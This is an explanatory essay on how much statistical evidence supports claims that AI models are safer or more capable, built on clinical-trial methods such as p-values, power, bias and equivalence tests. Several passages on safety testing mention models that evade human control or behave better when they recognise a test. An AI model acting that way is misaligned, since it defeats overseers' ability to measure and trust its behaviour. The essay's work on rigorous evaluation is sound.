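# How much evidence shows that an AI system has become safer or more capable

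## What is being claimed when an AI system is called safer or more capable?

AI developers, academic researchers and government institutes regularly publish findings about how well AI systems work and how safely they behave. Most of these findings now concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks with other software. A company may report that its new model solves more problems than the last one, a research group may report that office staff finish more work with the model, and a government institute may report that it gives dangerous help less often. These findings help companies decide whether to release a model, customers decide whether to buy it, and governments decide whether to restrict it.

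The evidence usually comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers), a trial that compares people who have the system with people who do not, or a safety test, which puts the model in situations where it could do harm and counts how often it does. Medical researchers have judged similar claims about drugs for decades, and most of the vocabulary for judging such claims comes from medicine and statistics.

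### The parts of a claim

"The new model is more capable" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. It leaves out much the same details that a claim about a drug needs. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that test medicines, defines a treatment effect by comparing the outcome of treatment with what would have happened to the same subjects under an alternative. It advises companies to specify four things before the trial: the treatments being compared, the population, the outcome and the figure that summarises the difference. Likewise, the effect of an AI model, tool or safeguard is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with a stated alternative.

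A model's name does not fully identify the system a claim is about. Test results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory during a test. Developers also change models and safety filters while a study is still running. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from interviews with 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance.

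What the model is compared with matters just as much. When the worry is that a model helps people do harm, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure how much the model adds to people's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already give them. By that definition, a model that flawlessly explains only what any textbook explains may have no effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes a common comparison in which one group works with AI tools and the other has only basic internet access.

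A complete claim also states the outcome, the people or tasks it covers, and the size of the change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a one-sentence template for this: in a given population and task, access to a given AI system caused a change of a given size, with its margin of uncertainty, in a given human outcome, compared with a given alternative, over a given period. A broader claim needs more evidence, and a claim that doesn't fit the template is probably an overreach. The guidelines are a proposal that nobody has yet tried in practice, but the template is useful even without the rest of them. The period is easy to forget. A trial run this month measures how well users do with a model today, and one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse this with how well users would do after a few years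 of practice with it.

### Higher scores, better-performing people, less misbehaviour

Three kinds of claim go by the names "safer" and "more capable", and their parts differ.

| | It scores higher than its predecessor | People do better with it than without it | It misbehaves less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | New model in a stated harness | Model together with its user | New model, or old model with a safeguard |
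| Compared with | Older model on the same tasks | Similar people without the model | Older model, or same model without the safeguard |
| Outcome | Share of tasks solved | What the people achieve | Share of test situations that end in a stated misbehaviour |
| Scope | Tasks like those in the benchmark | People and work like those in the trial | Situations like those in the test |

The word "uplift" has added to the confusion. It normally means how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. But according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. That change belongs in the first column of the table. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some uplift studies find that people do no better with AI.

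A model can score well on a test without benefiting the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 British adults each read a description of a patient and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search. Given the same descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without them did better. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and across the whole trial participants often didn't adopt the models' correct suggestions. It would therefore have been true to claim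 that these models could identify relevant conditions, but false to claim that they helped the public diagnose better. The three models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed since.

Other people can get a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students' training may explain why their result differed from that of the British adults, but the two trials can't establish this, because the cases also differed and medical training wasn't assigned at random. Anyone claiming that people diagnose better with AI still needs to specify which people.

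Claims about misbehaviour have the least settled outcome. Researchers in a drug trial can count deaths, but they have to infer an AI system's honesty, or its tendency to evade human control, from particular acts in particular tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore examines, claim by claim, whether each test measures the property in the claim. It omits one customary check, comparison with an established standard measure, because none exists for properties such as a model's awareness of its own situation. Benchmarks of ability have a milder form of the same problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that they measure abstract abilities only indirectly, unlike a ruler or a scale.

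### A trial with two groups of 100

An example makes the statistical terms easier to understand. Suppose researchers recruit 200 office workers who cannot program and give each of them four hours to write a small program that corrects the errors in a customer file. Everyone may use the internet, and a computer picks 100 of the workers at random to also get an AI model. At the end, 57 of the 100 with the model have a working program, compared with 45 of the 100 without it.

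Drawing lots to decide which workers get the model is called random assignment. If the workers had chosen for themselves, the keener ones might have taken the model, and they might have done better even without it. Random assignment prevents such systematic differences at the start, provided that nobody who enrols participants can foresee the next draw. It leaves only chance differences, whose likely size statisticians can calculate. If 15 of the workers with the model never open it, the researchers still count them in that group, because people who ignore a tool may differ from those who use it, and dropping them could bring back systematic differences between the groups. The result is therefore the effect of having access to the model, which is distinct from the effect of using it.

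The primary endpoint, the one outcome the researchers named beforehand to test their main claim, is whether a worker produced a working program within four hours. They also listed secondary endpoints, including whether a worker accidentally destroyed the original file. That happened to 12 workers without the model and 6 with it.

People commonly express the size of an effect as a difference or a ratio. The model raised the success rate from 45% to 57%, a difference of 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of 57/45, or about 1.27. For the destroyed files, the risk ratio is 0.5, so a company could truthfully announce in a press release either that the model halves accidents or that it leads to six fewer accidents per hundred workers. Readers need both figures, especially when the misbehaviour or accident is rare.

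The 12-point gap could be due to luck. If the model made no difference, the draw alone would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9 times in 100. The probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if there were no effect, is called the p-value, and here it is 0.09. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is "not significant". How strict the threshold should be is a separate question.

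The p-value is not the probability that the model is useless, because its calculation starts by assuming that there is no effect (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). The calculation also rests on other assumptions, for example that nobody picked this result for publication because of its p-value. The p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. In one of the paper's examples, two trials find the same difference of 3 units, but p is 0.13 in the less precise trial and 0.003 in the more precise one.

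A confidence interval is more informative. For the office workers, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +26 points, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a slight harm to a very large benefit. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind them held. Many people misread it as a 95% chance that the effect lies in this particular interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

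A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, which is how people wrongly interpret a 95% confidence interval. It requires a further assumption, the prior, which states how probable effects of various sizes were before the trial. Someone who expected a small effect, with about 95% probability that it lay within 20 points of zero, would get a 95% credible interval of roughly −3 to +19 points after taking the trial into account. A different prior would give a different interval, so readers need to know the prior to judge the result.

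A study's power, which researchers calculate when planning it, is the probability that it will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. With 100 workers in each group, and 45% succeeding without help, the trial has about an 80% chance of a significant result if the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, but only about 30% if it raises it by 10. A study that is unlikely to detect the effect it was meant to find is called underpowered, and this trial is badly underpowered for a 10-point effect. Even so, it is larger than most real studies of this kind, since the median number of participants was 110 across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

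Suppose finally that the researchers, disappointed by p = 0.09, go through the results again and notice that among workers over 50, 20 of 30 succeeded with the model and only 11 of 30 without it (p = 0.02). This is a post hoc analysis, one that researchers choose after seeing the data. It is also a subgroup finding, a claim that the effect differs between kinds of participants. The researchers could have split the workers by sex, education or typing speed instead, and would have noticed whichever split gave the most striking gap. Preregistration, in which researchers deposit a public, dated record of their hypotheses and analyses before they examine the data, lets outsiders tell planned analyses from post hoc ones. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, requires reports to give the date of registration and state where to find the protocol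 and analysis plan.

### Accept, abandon or leave undecided

The conclusion an employer should draw from the office trial depends on the smallest effect that would change the employer's decision, called the smallest effect of interest. This number has to come from outside the trial. For example, if the model is worth its price only when it raises the success rate by at least 10 points, the smallest effect of interest is 10 points.

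A reader can accept a claim when the evidence for it is strong enough for the decision at hand, and should abandon it when the evidence reasonably rules out an effect of the size claimed. If the data are consistent with both a worthwhile effect and a negligible one, the claim remains undecided. The interval from −2 to +26 points leaves the claim undecided because it includes zero as well as effects of 10, 15 and 20 points.

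In a larger hypothetical trial, with 1,200 workers in each group, 46% succeed with the model and 45% without it. The p-value is 0.62 and the 95% interval runs from −3 to +5 points. This result is also "not significant", but every value in the interval is well below 10, so the employer can reject the idea that the model helps enough to be worth buying. (An equivalence test formalizes this comparison with a limit.) Calling both trials "not significant" hides the difference between them. Greenland and colleagues make a related point with two intervals, one from 5 to 40 and the other from −5 to 10. Only the first excludes zero, but the second is more precise because it is less than half as wide (15 units against 35).

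The verdict also depends on how strong the claim is. If the original success rates of 57% and 45% had come from 1,000 workers in each group, the interval would run from about 8 to 16 points. That would be good support for "the model helps" but would leave "the model helps by at least 10 points" undecided. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the general rule for AI tests that readers judge a particular claim, and that stronger claims need more evidence. An employer or a regulator may have to act while a claim is undecided, but acting does not settle the claim.

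### Random error and bias

All these intervals account only for random error, not for bias. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) explain the difference in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence. If the same study were repeated many times, random error alone would scatter the results around the right answer, whereas bias would make them wrong on average.

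More data reduce random error. Four times as many office workers would make the interval about half as wide. Benchmark scores also have random error, but their publishers often don't report it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of benchmark studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Collecting more data does not reduce bias. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the group without AI may use commercial AI tools after hours. Suppose that a quarter of the office workers without the model do so, that it helps them as much as it helps the others, and that the true effect is 12 points. Their group's success rate rises from 45% to 48%, so the trial's estimate will tend to be about 9 points. With 10,000 workers in each group, the interval would be narrow, from about 7.6 to 10.4 points, but would exclude the true effect.

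Here the bias makes the model look less useful than it is. In a safety test, bias can easily make a model look safer than it is. If a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested, adding ten thousand test situations will give a more precise measure of its behaviour in tests but no information about its behaviour elsewhere. A larger sample doesn't fix a poorly chosen outcome either. With the wrong outcome, even a flawless trial gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". Higgins and colleagues add that it is usually impossible to tell how far bias has moved the result of a particular study, so reviewers have to judge the risk of bias from how the researchers designed and ran the study.

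## How much evidence is enough to accept a claim?

Suppose the researchers behind the office trial have removed every bias they know of, so that only luck could make their result misleading. They still have to decide how improbable that luck must be before they accept that the model helps. Most fields use a fixed p-value threshold, which is 0.05 in much of medicine and psychology but about 0.0000003 in particle physics.

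### Why a p-value below 0.05 is not proof

Medical researchers usually call a trial positive when the p-value for its primary endpoint falls below 0.05. Pocock and Stone (2016), in *The Primary Outcome Is Positive*, argue that doctors normally need such a result before they adopt a treatment, but that it isn't enough by itself. Pocock and Stone would ask for something like p < 0.001 as proof beyond reasonable doubt. One of their examples is SAINT I, a trial of the drug NXY-059 in stroke patients. The p-value for disability after 90 days was 0.038, but two important secondary endpoints showed no benefit. Researchers then ran a larger trial, SAINT II, got a p-value of 0.33 and concluded that the drug was ineffective.

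A low p-value also doesn't mean that the effect is worth having. In a trial of 18,144 heart patients, 32.7% of those who took a statin and the drug ezetimibe had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within seven years, compared with 34.7% of those who took a statin and a placebo. The p-value was 0.016, yet an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended against adding to ezetimibe's label that it prevents such events.

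An endpoint that combines several outcomes can be even more misleading. In a trial of cariporide, a drug for people having heart bypass surgery, the combined rate of deaths and heart attacks fell (p = 0.0002). Heart attacks had become less common, but deaths had become more common, which ended the drug's prospects for this use. Similarly, an AI model's overall safety score could improve because the model insults users less often, even though it gives out working recipes for poison more often.

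Pocock and Stone are also wary of small trials and trials that stop early. In one small trial, 1 of 41 patients who took N-acetylcysteine suffered kidney damage, compared with 9 of 42 on placebo (p = 0.01). Reviewers later pooled ten trials with 1,916 patients and found the evidence too weak and inconsistent to support the drug. Stopping early because the interim results look good tends to exaggerate the effect, since the estimate fluctuates and investigators are most likely to stop when it happens to be high. A developer who keeps testing two models and stops as soon as the new one is ahead will exaggerate its lead in the same way.

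### How often a significant finding is true

Pocock and Stone write that a p-value of 0.05 carries a 5% risk of a false positive. That is the risk when a treatment does not work. The share of positive findings that are false may be much larger, though readers can easily confuse the two. That share depends on the statistical power of the studies and on how many of the tested claims were true, as John Ioannidis argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005).

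Imagine that researchers test 1,000 changes that might make AI models safer, and that 200 of the changes really do. If every test has a power of 0.8, the researchers detect 160 of the 200. With a threshold of 0.05, they also get a positive result for 5% of the 800 useless changes, which is 40. Of their 200 positive findings, 160 are true, or 80%. In general, if π is the share of tested claims that are true and α is the threshold, the share of positive findings that are true is

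π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

| Threshold | Power | True claims that pass (of 200) | False claims that pass (of 800) | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 72 | 40 | 64% |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 160 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 100 | 4 | 96% |

In the last row, the researchers adopt the stricter threshold but keep the sample sizes of the first row. Their positive findings become much more reliable, but they miss 100 of the 200 useful changes instead of 40.

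These percentages are averages over all significant findings, including those with tiny p-values. A finding that only just reaches 0.05 is weaker evidence, and we can use the likelihood ratio to calculate how much weaker. This ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Multiplying a claim's odds before the study by the likelihood ratio gives its odds afterward. For example, a claim with a 20% probability has odds of 1 to 4. If we know only that a test with a power of 0.8 came out significant at 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16, so the odds become 4 to 1, which is the 80% in the table.

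In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) calculate that a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the assumed effect size. (They call this ratio a Bayes factor, the usual name when one of the hypotheses covers several possible effects.) If the claim had a 20% probability of being true before the result, it now has a probability between 38% and 46%, so it is still more likely false than true even though the result is "significant". A p-value of exactly 0.005 gives a likelihood ratio of about 14 to 26, which raises the probability from 20% to between 78% and 87%.

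All of this assumes that the studies are unbiased. Ioannidis also worked out the effect of bias. Suppose that researchers get a positive result in one in ten of the tests that should have come out negative, for example by trying several analyses and reporting the best one. With a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, the share of positive results that are true falls from 80% to 59%. With the stricter threshold of 0.005, it falls from 98% to 66%, if researchers find that threshold just as easy to get past. A strict threshold is therefore a poor substitute for an unbiased study.

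### Should the threshold be 0.005?

Benjamin and colleagues want researchers who claim a new discovery to use a p-value threshold of 0.005, and to call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They estimate that psychologists test about one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. At those odds, however high the power, at least a third of findings significant at 0.05 are false, compared with at least 5% at 0.005. They also cite replication projects. In psychology, 50% of the findings with an original p-value below 0.005 held up, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, but from only 16 studies. Keeping the power at 80% under the new threshold takes about 70% more participants.

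Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) respond in *Justify your alpha*. They agree that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but they reject a new universal threshold. They point out that the difference between the replication rates in psychology has a p-value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by the proposal's own standard. Findings just under 0.05 may also replicate poorly because some researchers kept reanalysing their data until the p-value fell below 0.05. Nobody has representative data on how many of the hypotheses scientists test are true. The larger samples needed to meet a stricter threshold would use money that could pay for replications, and would push researchers towards people who are easy to recruit, such as students.

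Lakens and colleagues would drop the phrase "statistically significant". They want researchers to choose a threshold, which could be higher or lower than 0.05, before they collect data and to justify it, ideally by weighing the consequences of the possible errors. This seems the better rule for AI, where the price of more data varies widely. A developer can often add 70% more benchmark questions by paying for some computing time, while researchers who need 70% more biologists in a laboratory may have to give up the study.

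Other fields also have particular reasons for their much stricter thresholds. Geneticists use 0.00000005 when they search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease. Lakens and colleagues explain that this only corrects for the number of comparisons, since the chance of at least one false positive across a million of them is still about 5%. Particle physicists traditionally announce a discovery at five sigma, which means five standard deviations from what they would expect if there were no new particle, or a p-value of about 0.0000003. They too search in many places, and many of the particles they look for are unlikely to exist. If a particle has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and the search has a power of 0.8, a result significant at 0.05 raises the probability that the particle exists to only about 0.2%, whereas a five-sigma result raises it to more than 99%. Even so, some physicists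 want the threshold to depend on how surprising a result is and how much it would matter.

A five-sigma threshold doesn't protect against bias either. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six sigma. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

### One trial or two?

Regulators can also demand stronger evidence by asking for a second study. US law lets a company sell a new drug only if "adequate and well-controlled investigations" show that it works. People generally took this to mean two trials until a 1997 law stated that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could be enough, according to the official notice for FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies.

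The statistical case for two trials is simple. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, calculate that of 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would pass one trial by luck but only 6 would pass two. (At a threshold of 0.05, half of the lucky results favour the drug and half count against it, so the chance of a lucky success is 0.025 in one trial and 0.025 × 0.025 in two.)

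A single large trial can protect against luck as well as two smaller ones, with less risk of rejecting a useful drug. If two trials each have a power of 0.8, a useful drug has only a 0.64 probability of passing both. One trial with as many patients as the two together has a power of about 0.77, even with a threshold strict enough that only 6 in 10,000 useless drugs pass, the same proportion as with two trials. But other investigators can run a second trial in other hospitals and with other methods, which makes a mistake in the first less likely to recur. An AI developer who repeats a benchmark with the same questions, scoring and harness doesn't get this advantage.

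In their February 2026 article, Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's new default. They argued that laboratory studies of how a drug works can now do much of what a second trial used to do, and that a poor comparison group or a dubious endpoint can mislead the agency even when there are four trials. The FDA would still ask for more than one trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial has a weakness.

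The agency's leaders announced a one-trial default, but the agency has not formally adopted one. The draft guidance followed in June, and FDA lists the one-trial route ahead of the route with several trials. But according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), a legal analysis, the draft treats one trial as a routine option without explicitly making it the default. In late August FDA still marked the document "Not for implementation", and both officials have left.

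The two-trial rule had weakened in practice long before. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug's approval was one. The research firm AgencyIQ found that 66% of new drugs of the main type relied on a single trial in 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The number of trials alone was thus a poor guide to what the FDA would accept. Under the draft, the amount of confirmatory evidence a company needs depends on how persuasive its one trial is, which is a sensible way to treat evidence from different sources.

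### Weighing the costs of a wrong decision

FDA also accepts somewhat more uncertainty in what it calls critical settings, because rejecting or delaying a drug that works does harm too. That reasoning leads to a general rule. Let q be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − q) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of q × R. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − q) × A is less than q × R, and therefore when

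q > A / (A + R).

The probability needed to accept a claim depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false acceptance to the harm from a false rejection. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the claim needs a probability above 90%.

The figures in these three examples are invented. An employer wonders whether an AI model raises productivity enough to justify its price. Buying the model would waste $50,000 if it doesn't, and not buying it would lose $150,000 if it does, so the employer should buy it if the probability that it does is above 25%. A developer claims that a new safeguard makes a model safe to release. If releasing an unsafe model is 99 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, accepting the claim requires a probability above 99%. A government institute suspects that a model gives criminals serious help with making poisons. If ignoring a real danger is 99 times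 as bad as taking needless precautions, the institute should act on its suspicion if the probability is above 1%.

Suppose each of the 1,000 claims starts with a 20% probability of being true, and researchers test each one once with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05. A positive result raises the probability to 80%, as before. A null result lowers it to 5%, because 40 of the 200 true claims and 760 of the 800 false ones get null results.

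| Claim | Act on it above | After a positive result (80%) | After a null result (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model raises productivity enough | 25% | Buy | Don't buy |
| The safeguard makes the model safe to release | 99% | Don't release yet | Don't release |
| The model gives serious help with poisons | 1% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

The same 80% is more than enough for the purchase but far too low for the release. People are most likely to get the last row wrong. A null result from a test with respectable power still leaves a 5% chance of a serious danger, which is too high to call off the precautions. The test would have needed more than 96% power to bring that chance below 1%. A null result from an underpowered test would hardly lower the chance at all.

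The developer of the safeguard has to raise the odds that the claim is true from 1 to 4 to 99 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 396. One positive result at a threshold of 0.005, with a power of 0.8, gives a ratio of only 160. A second, independent test with the same power that is significant at 0.05 would multiply this ratio by 16 and raise the probability that the claim is true to 99.8%. This multiplication is invalid if the two tests share a flaw, because they are then not independent.

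Decision-makers can often collect more data first, and the rule shows how much that data is worth. Before any trial, the employer's best choice is not to buy, which has an expected cost of $30,000 (a 20% chance of losing $150,000). After the trial in the example, the employer could still buy a useless model that passed (a 4% chance of losing $50,000) or reject a useful one that failed (a 4% chance of losing $150,000). These errors have a combined expected cost of $8,000, so the employer should be willing to pay up to $22,000 for the trial, or less if waiting for the result is expensive.

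The rule's weakness is that its inputs are uncertain. The 20% was an assumption, and someone who started at 5% would be only 46% confident in the claim after the same positive result. The harm from a disaster is also hard to estimate. But someone who refuses to estimate any probability or harm will still end up releasing the model or holding it back, and others will find it harder to see why.

### Who should weigh the costs?

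An institute that takes precautions against a danger with a probability of 5% does not believe that the danger is real, so it sounds odd to say that the institute "accepts" it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should accept claims at all or only state how probable they are.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, he said, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that scientists can't do their job without making value judgements.

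Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that people use the same hypothesis to make many decisions. Doctors giving polio vaccine to children need more confidence that it is free of live virus than vets giving it to animals, so there is no single level of confidence at which a scientist should accept that the vaccine is free of it. Jeffrey thought scientists should report the probability and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. Jeffrey answered that someone can be 80% confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about their confidence.

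In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh the consequences of different errors when they classify data, before anyone can calculate a probability. She discusses studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who classifies doubtful cases as tumours will raise more false alarms, while one who classifies them as harmless will miss more cancers.

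Jeffrey seems to be right about the final verdict on an AI system. The employer and the developer in the example could both use a published probability of 80%, although it leads one of them to buy and the other to wait. Knowing only that researchers had "accepted" the claim would help neither of them much. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that their proposal concerns standards of evidence and not "standards for policy action".

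But Jeffrey's advice is hard to follow for every judgement. Suppose that graders read 1,000 answers from a model and find 20 that are clearly dangerous and 40 that are borderline. The rate of dangerous answers is 2% without the borderline ones and 6% with them, so if a regulator's limit is 3%, the result depends on whether they count. The graders can publish both figures. But ten such choices would produce 1,024 combinations, so the graders have to settle most of them themselves. Douglas is right that the consequences of error are a legitimate reason to settle a doubtful case one way or the other. Those consequences can also justify asking for more evidence, though they don't make the existing evidence any stronger. The graders should settle doubtful cases before they know which choice favours the model, and then publish the few choices that change the result.

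Rudner's account fits institutions better than it fits researchers. The FDA has to approve or refuse a drug; it can't answer a company's application with a probability. An AI developer that tests its own model and then decides whether to release it acts as both researcher and institution, and it may weigh the consequences of a mistake differently from the public. In the safeguard example, a developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe release would set the threshold at about 91% instead of 99%. At a probability of 95%, it would release the model, against the public's interest. Some developers have adopted their own thresholds, but outsiders can apply a stricter one only if the developer also publishes its probability estimate and the choices behind it.

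## What does it mean when a study's main result shows no effect?

A study's main result is null when the researchers did not detect an effect on the primary endpoint, usually because its p-value was above 0.05. Doctors often call such a trial "negative". Altman and Bland (1995) object in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that this word suggests the researchers have shown there is no difference, when usually they have only failed to show that there is one.

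One example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled only 100. With 100 patients, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, which is no better than the chance of a false positive if there was no difference. They concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

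Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can cost lives. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, only five had significant results, but when reviewers pooled the trials, the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the many null results for a long delay before doctors recognised the value of streptokinase, the main drug in these trials. In 1995, they also questioned reassurances that there was no evidence of some danger, such as people catching BSE ("mad cow disease") from cattle. In March 1996, the British government announced that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new and fatal brain disease.

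Researchers still often make the mistake of treating a non-significant result as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, and estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles made this mistake. Some readers will find this count harsh, because it includes mild phrases such as "the groups were similar". But they also estimate that 54% to 62% explicitly claimed that there was no effect in the wider population. None of the 599 articles stated a smallest effect of interest, so readers had nothing to compare the results with.

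### What the interval excludes

A null result counts against a claim only if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. In a letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland criticise researchers who concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent ear infections. The researchers' interval included a reduction of 18 percentage points in the risk of further infections, which many parents would presumably want for their children.

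Likelihood ratios show how much the two office trials' null results differ. The smaller trial's 12-point estimate is about four times as probable with a true benefit of 10 points as with no benefit, which is weak evidence that the model is worth buying. The larger trial's 1-point estimate is more than 10,000 times as probable with no benefit as with a true benefit of 10 points, which is very strong evidence that the model isn't worth buying.

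### Equivalence tests

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, because the effect could always be too small for the sample to detect. But researchers can show that an effect is too small to matter, usually with two one-sided tests, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists.

Suppose a developer adds a safety filter to a coding model and wants to show that the filter changes the share of tasks the model solves by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. The developer first assumes a true change of +2 points and calculates the probability of an estimate at least as low as the observed one. The developer then assumes a true change of −2 points and calculates the probability of an estimate at least as high. If both probabilities are below 0.05, the data are hard to reconcile with a change of 2 points or more either way, and the developer can call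 the two versions equivalent within that limit.

Suppose the estimate is +0.5 points, with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.6. The estimate is then (2 − 0.5)/0.6 = 2.5 standard errors below the upper limit of 2 and (0.5 + 2)/0.6 = 4.2 above the lower limit of −2. The two p-values are 0.006 and 0.00002, so the filter passes. A quicker way to reach the same result is to check that the 90% interval, 0.5 ± 1.645 × 0.6, or about −0.5 to 1.5, lies entirely between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests cuts off 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true change can't be beyond both limits at once.

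If the standard error is 2 instead of 0.6, the same estimate has a 90% interval from about −2.8 to 3.8. The equivalence test's two p-values are 0.23 and 0.11, so the result is undecided. An ordinary test against zero gives p = 0.40 in the precise study and p = 0.80 in the imprecise one. Someone who took a high p-value as evidence of no effect would therefore wrongly trust the imprecise study more.

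Lakens points out that combining the ordinary test with the equivalence test gives four possible conclusions. The table shows an example of each, with an equivalence limit of 2 points in either direction.

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No change detected, and any change is negligible |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | There is a change, but it is negligible |
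| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | There is a change, and it may matter |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −3.4 to 4.4 | −2.8 to 3.8 | Undecided |

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If the AI model had no effect on the office workers, the researchers would need about 420 workers in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 10 points, and about 1,700 to show that it is smaller than 5. With only 100 workers in each group and success rates near 45%, the 90% interval extends almost 12 points on either side of the estimate, so the trial could not have shown equivalence within 10 points, whatever its result.

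### Who sets the limit, and when?

A claim that two things are equivalent depends on how much they are allowed to differ, because almost any two things are equivalent if the limit is wide enough. Drug regulators set some limits. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) says that two versions of a drug count as equivalent in the body if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 and 1.25. Patients' reports can also supply a limit. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a scale on which people with lower back pain mark its intensity along a 100-millimetre line. They say that they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" when the mark moves by 9 millimetres, so a treatment that moves it less is probably not worth much to them.

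Psychologists rarely have such a standard. Lakens suggests that those with no better basis for a limit use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. For instance, a study with two groups of 100 people has an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.41 standard deviations if the true effect is zero. This at least makes the study's limitations visible. But a study's resources don't determine which effects matter, and he concedes that such a limit can't show that an effect is too small for anyone to care about.

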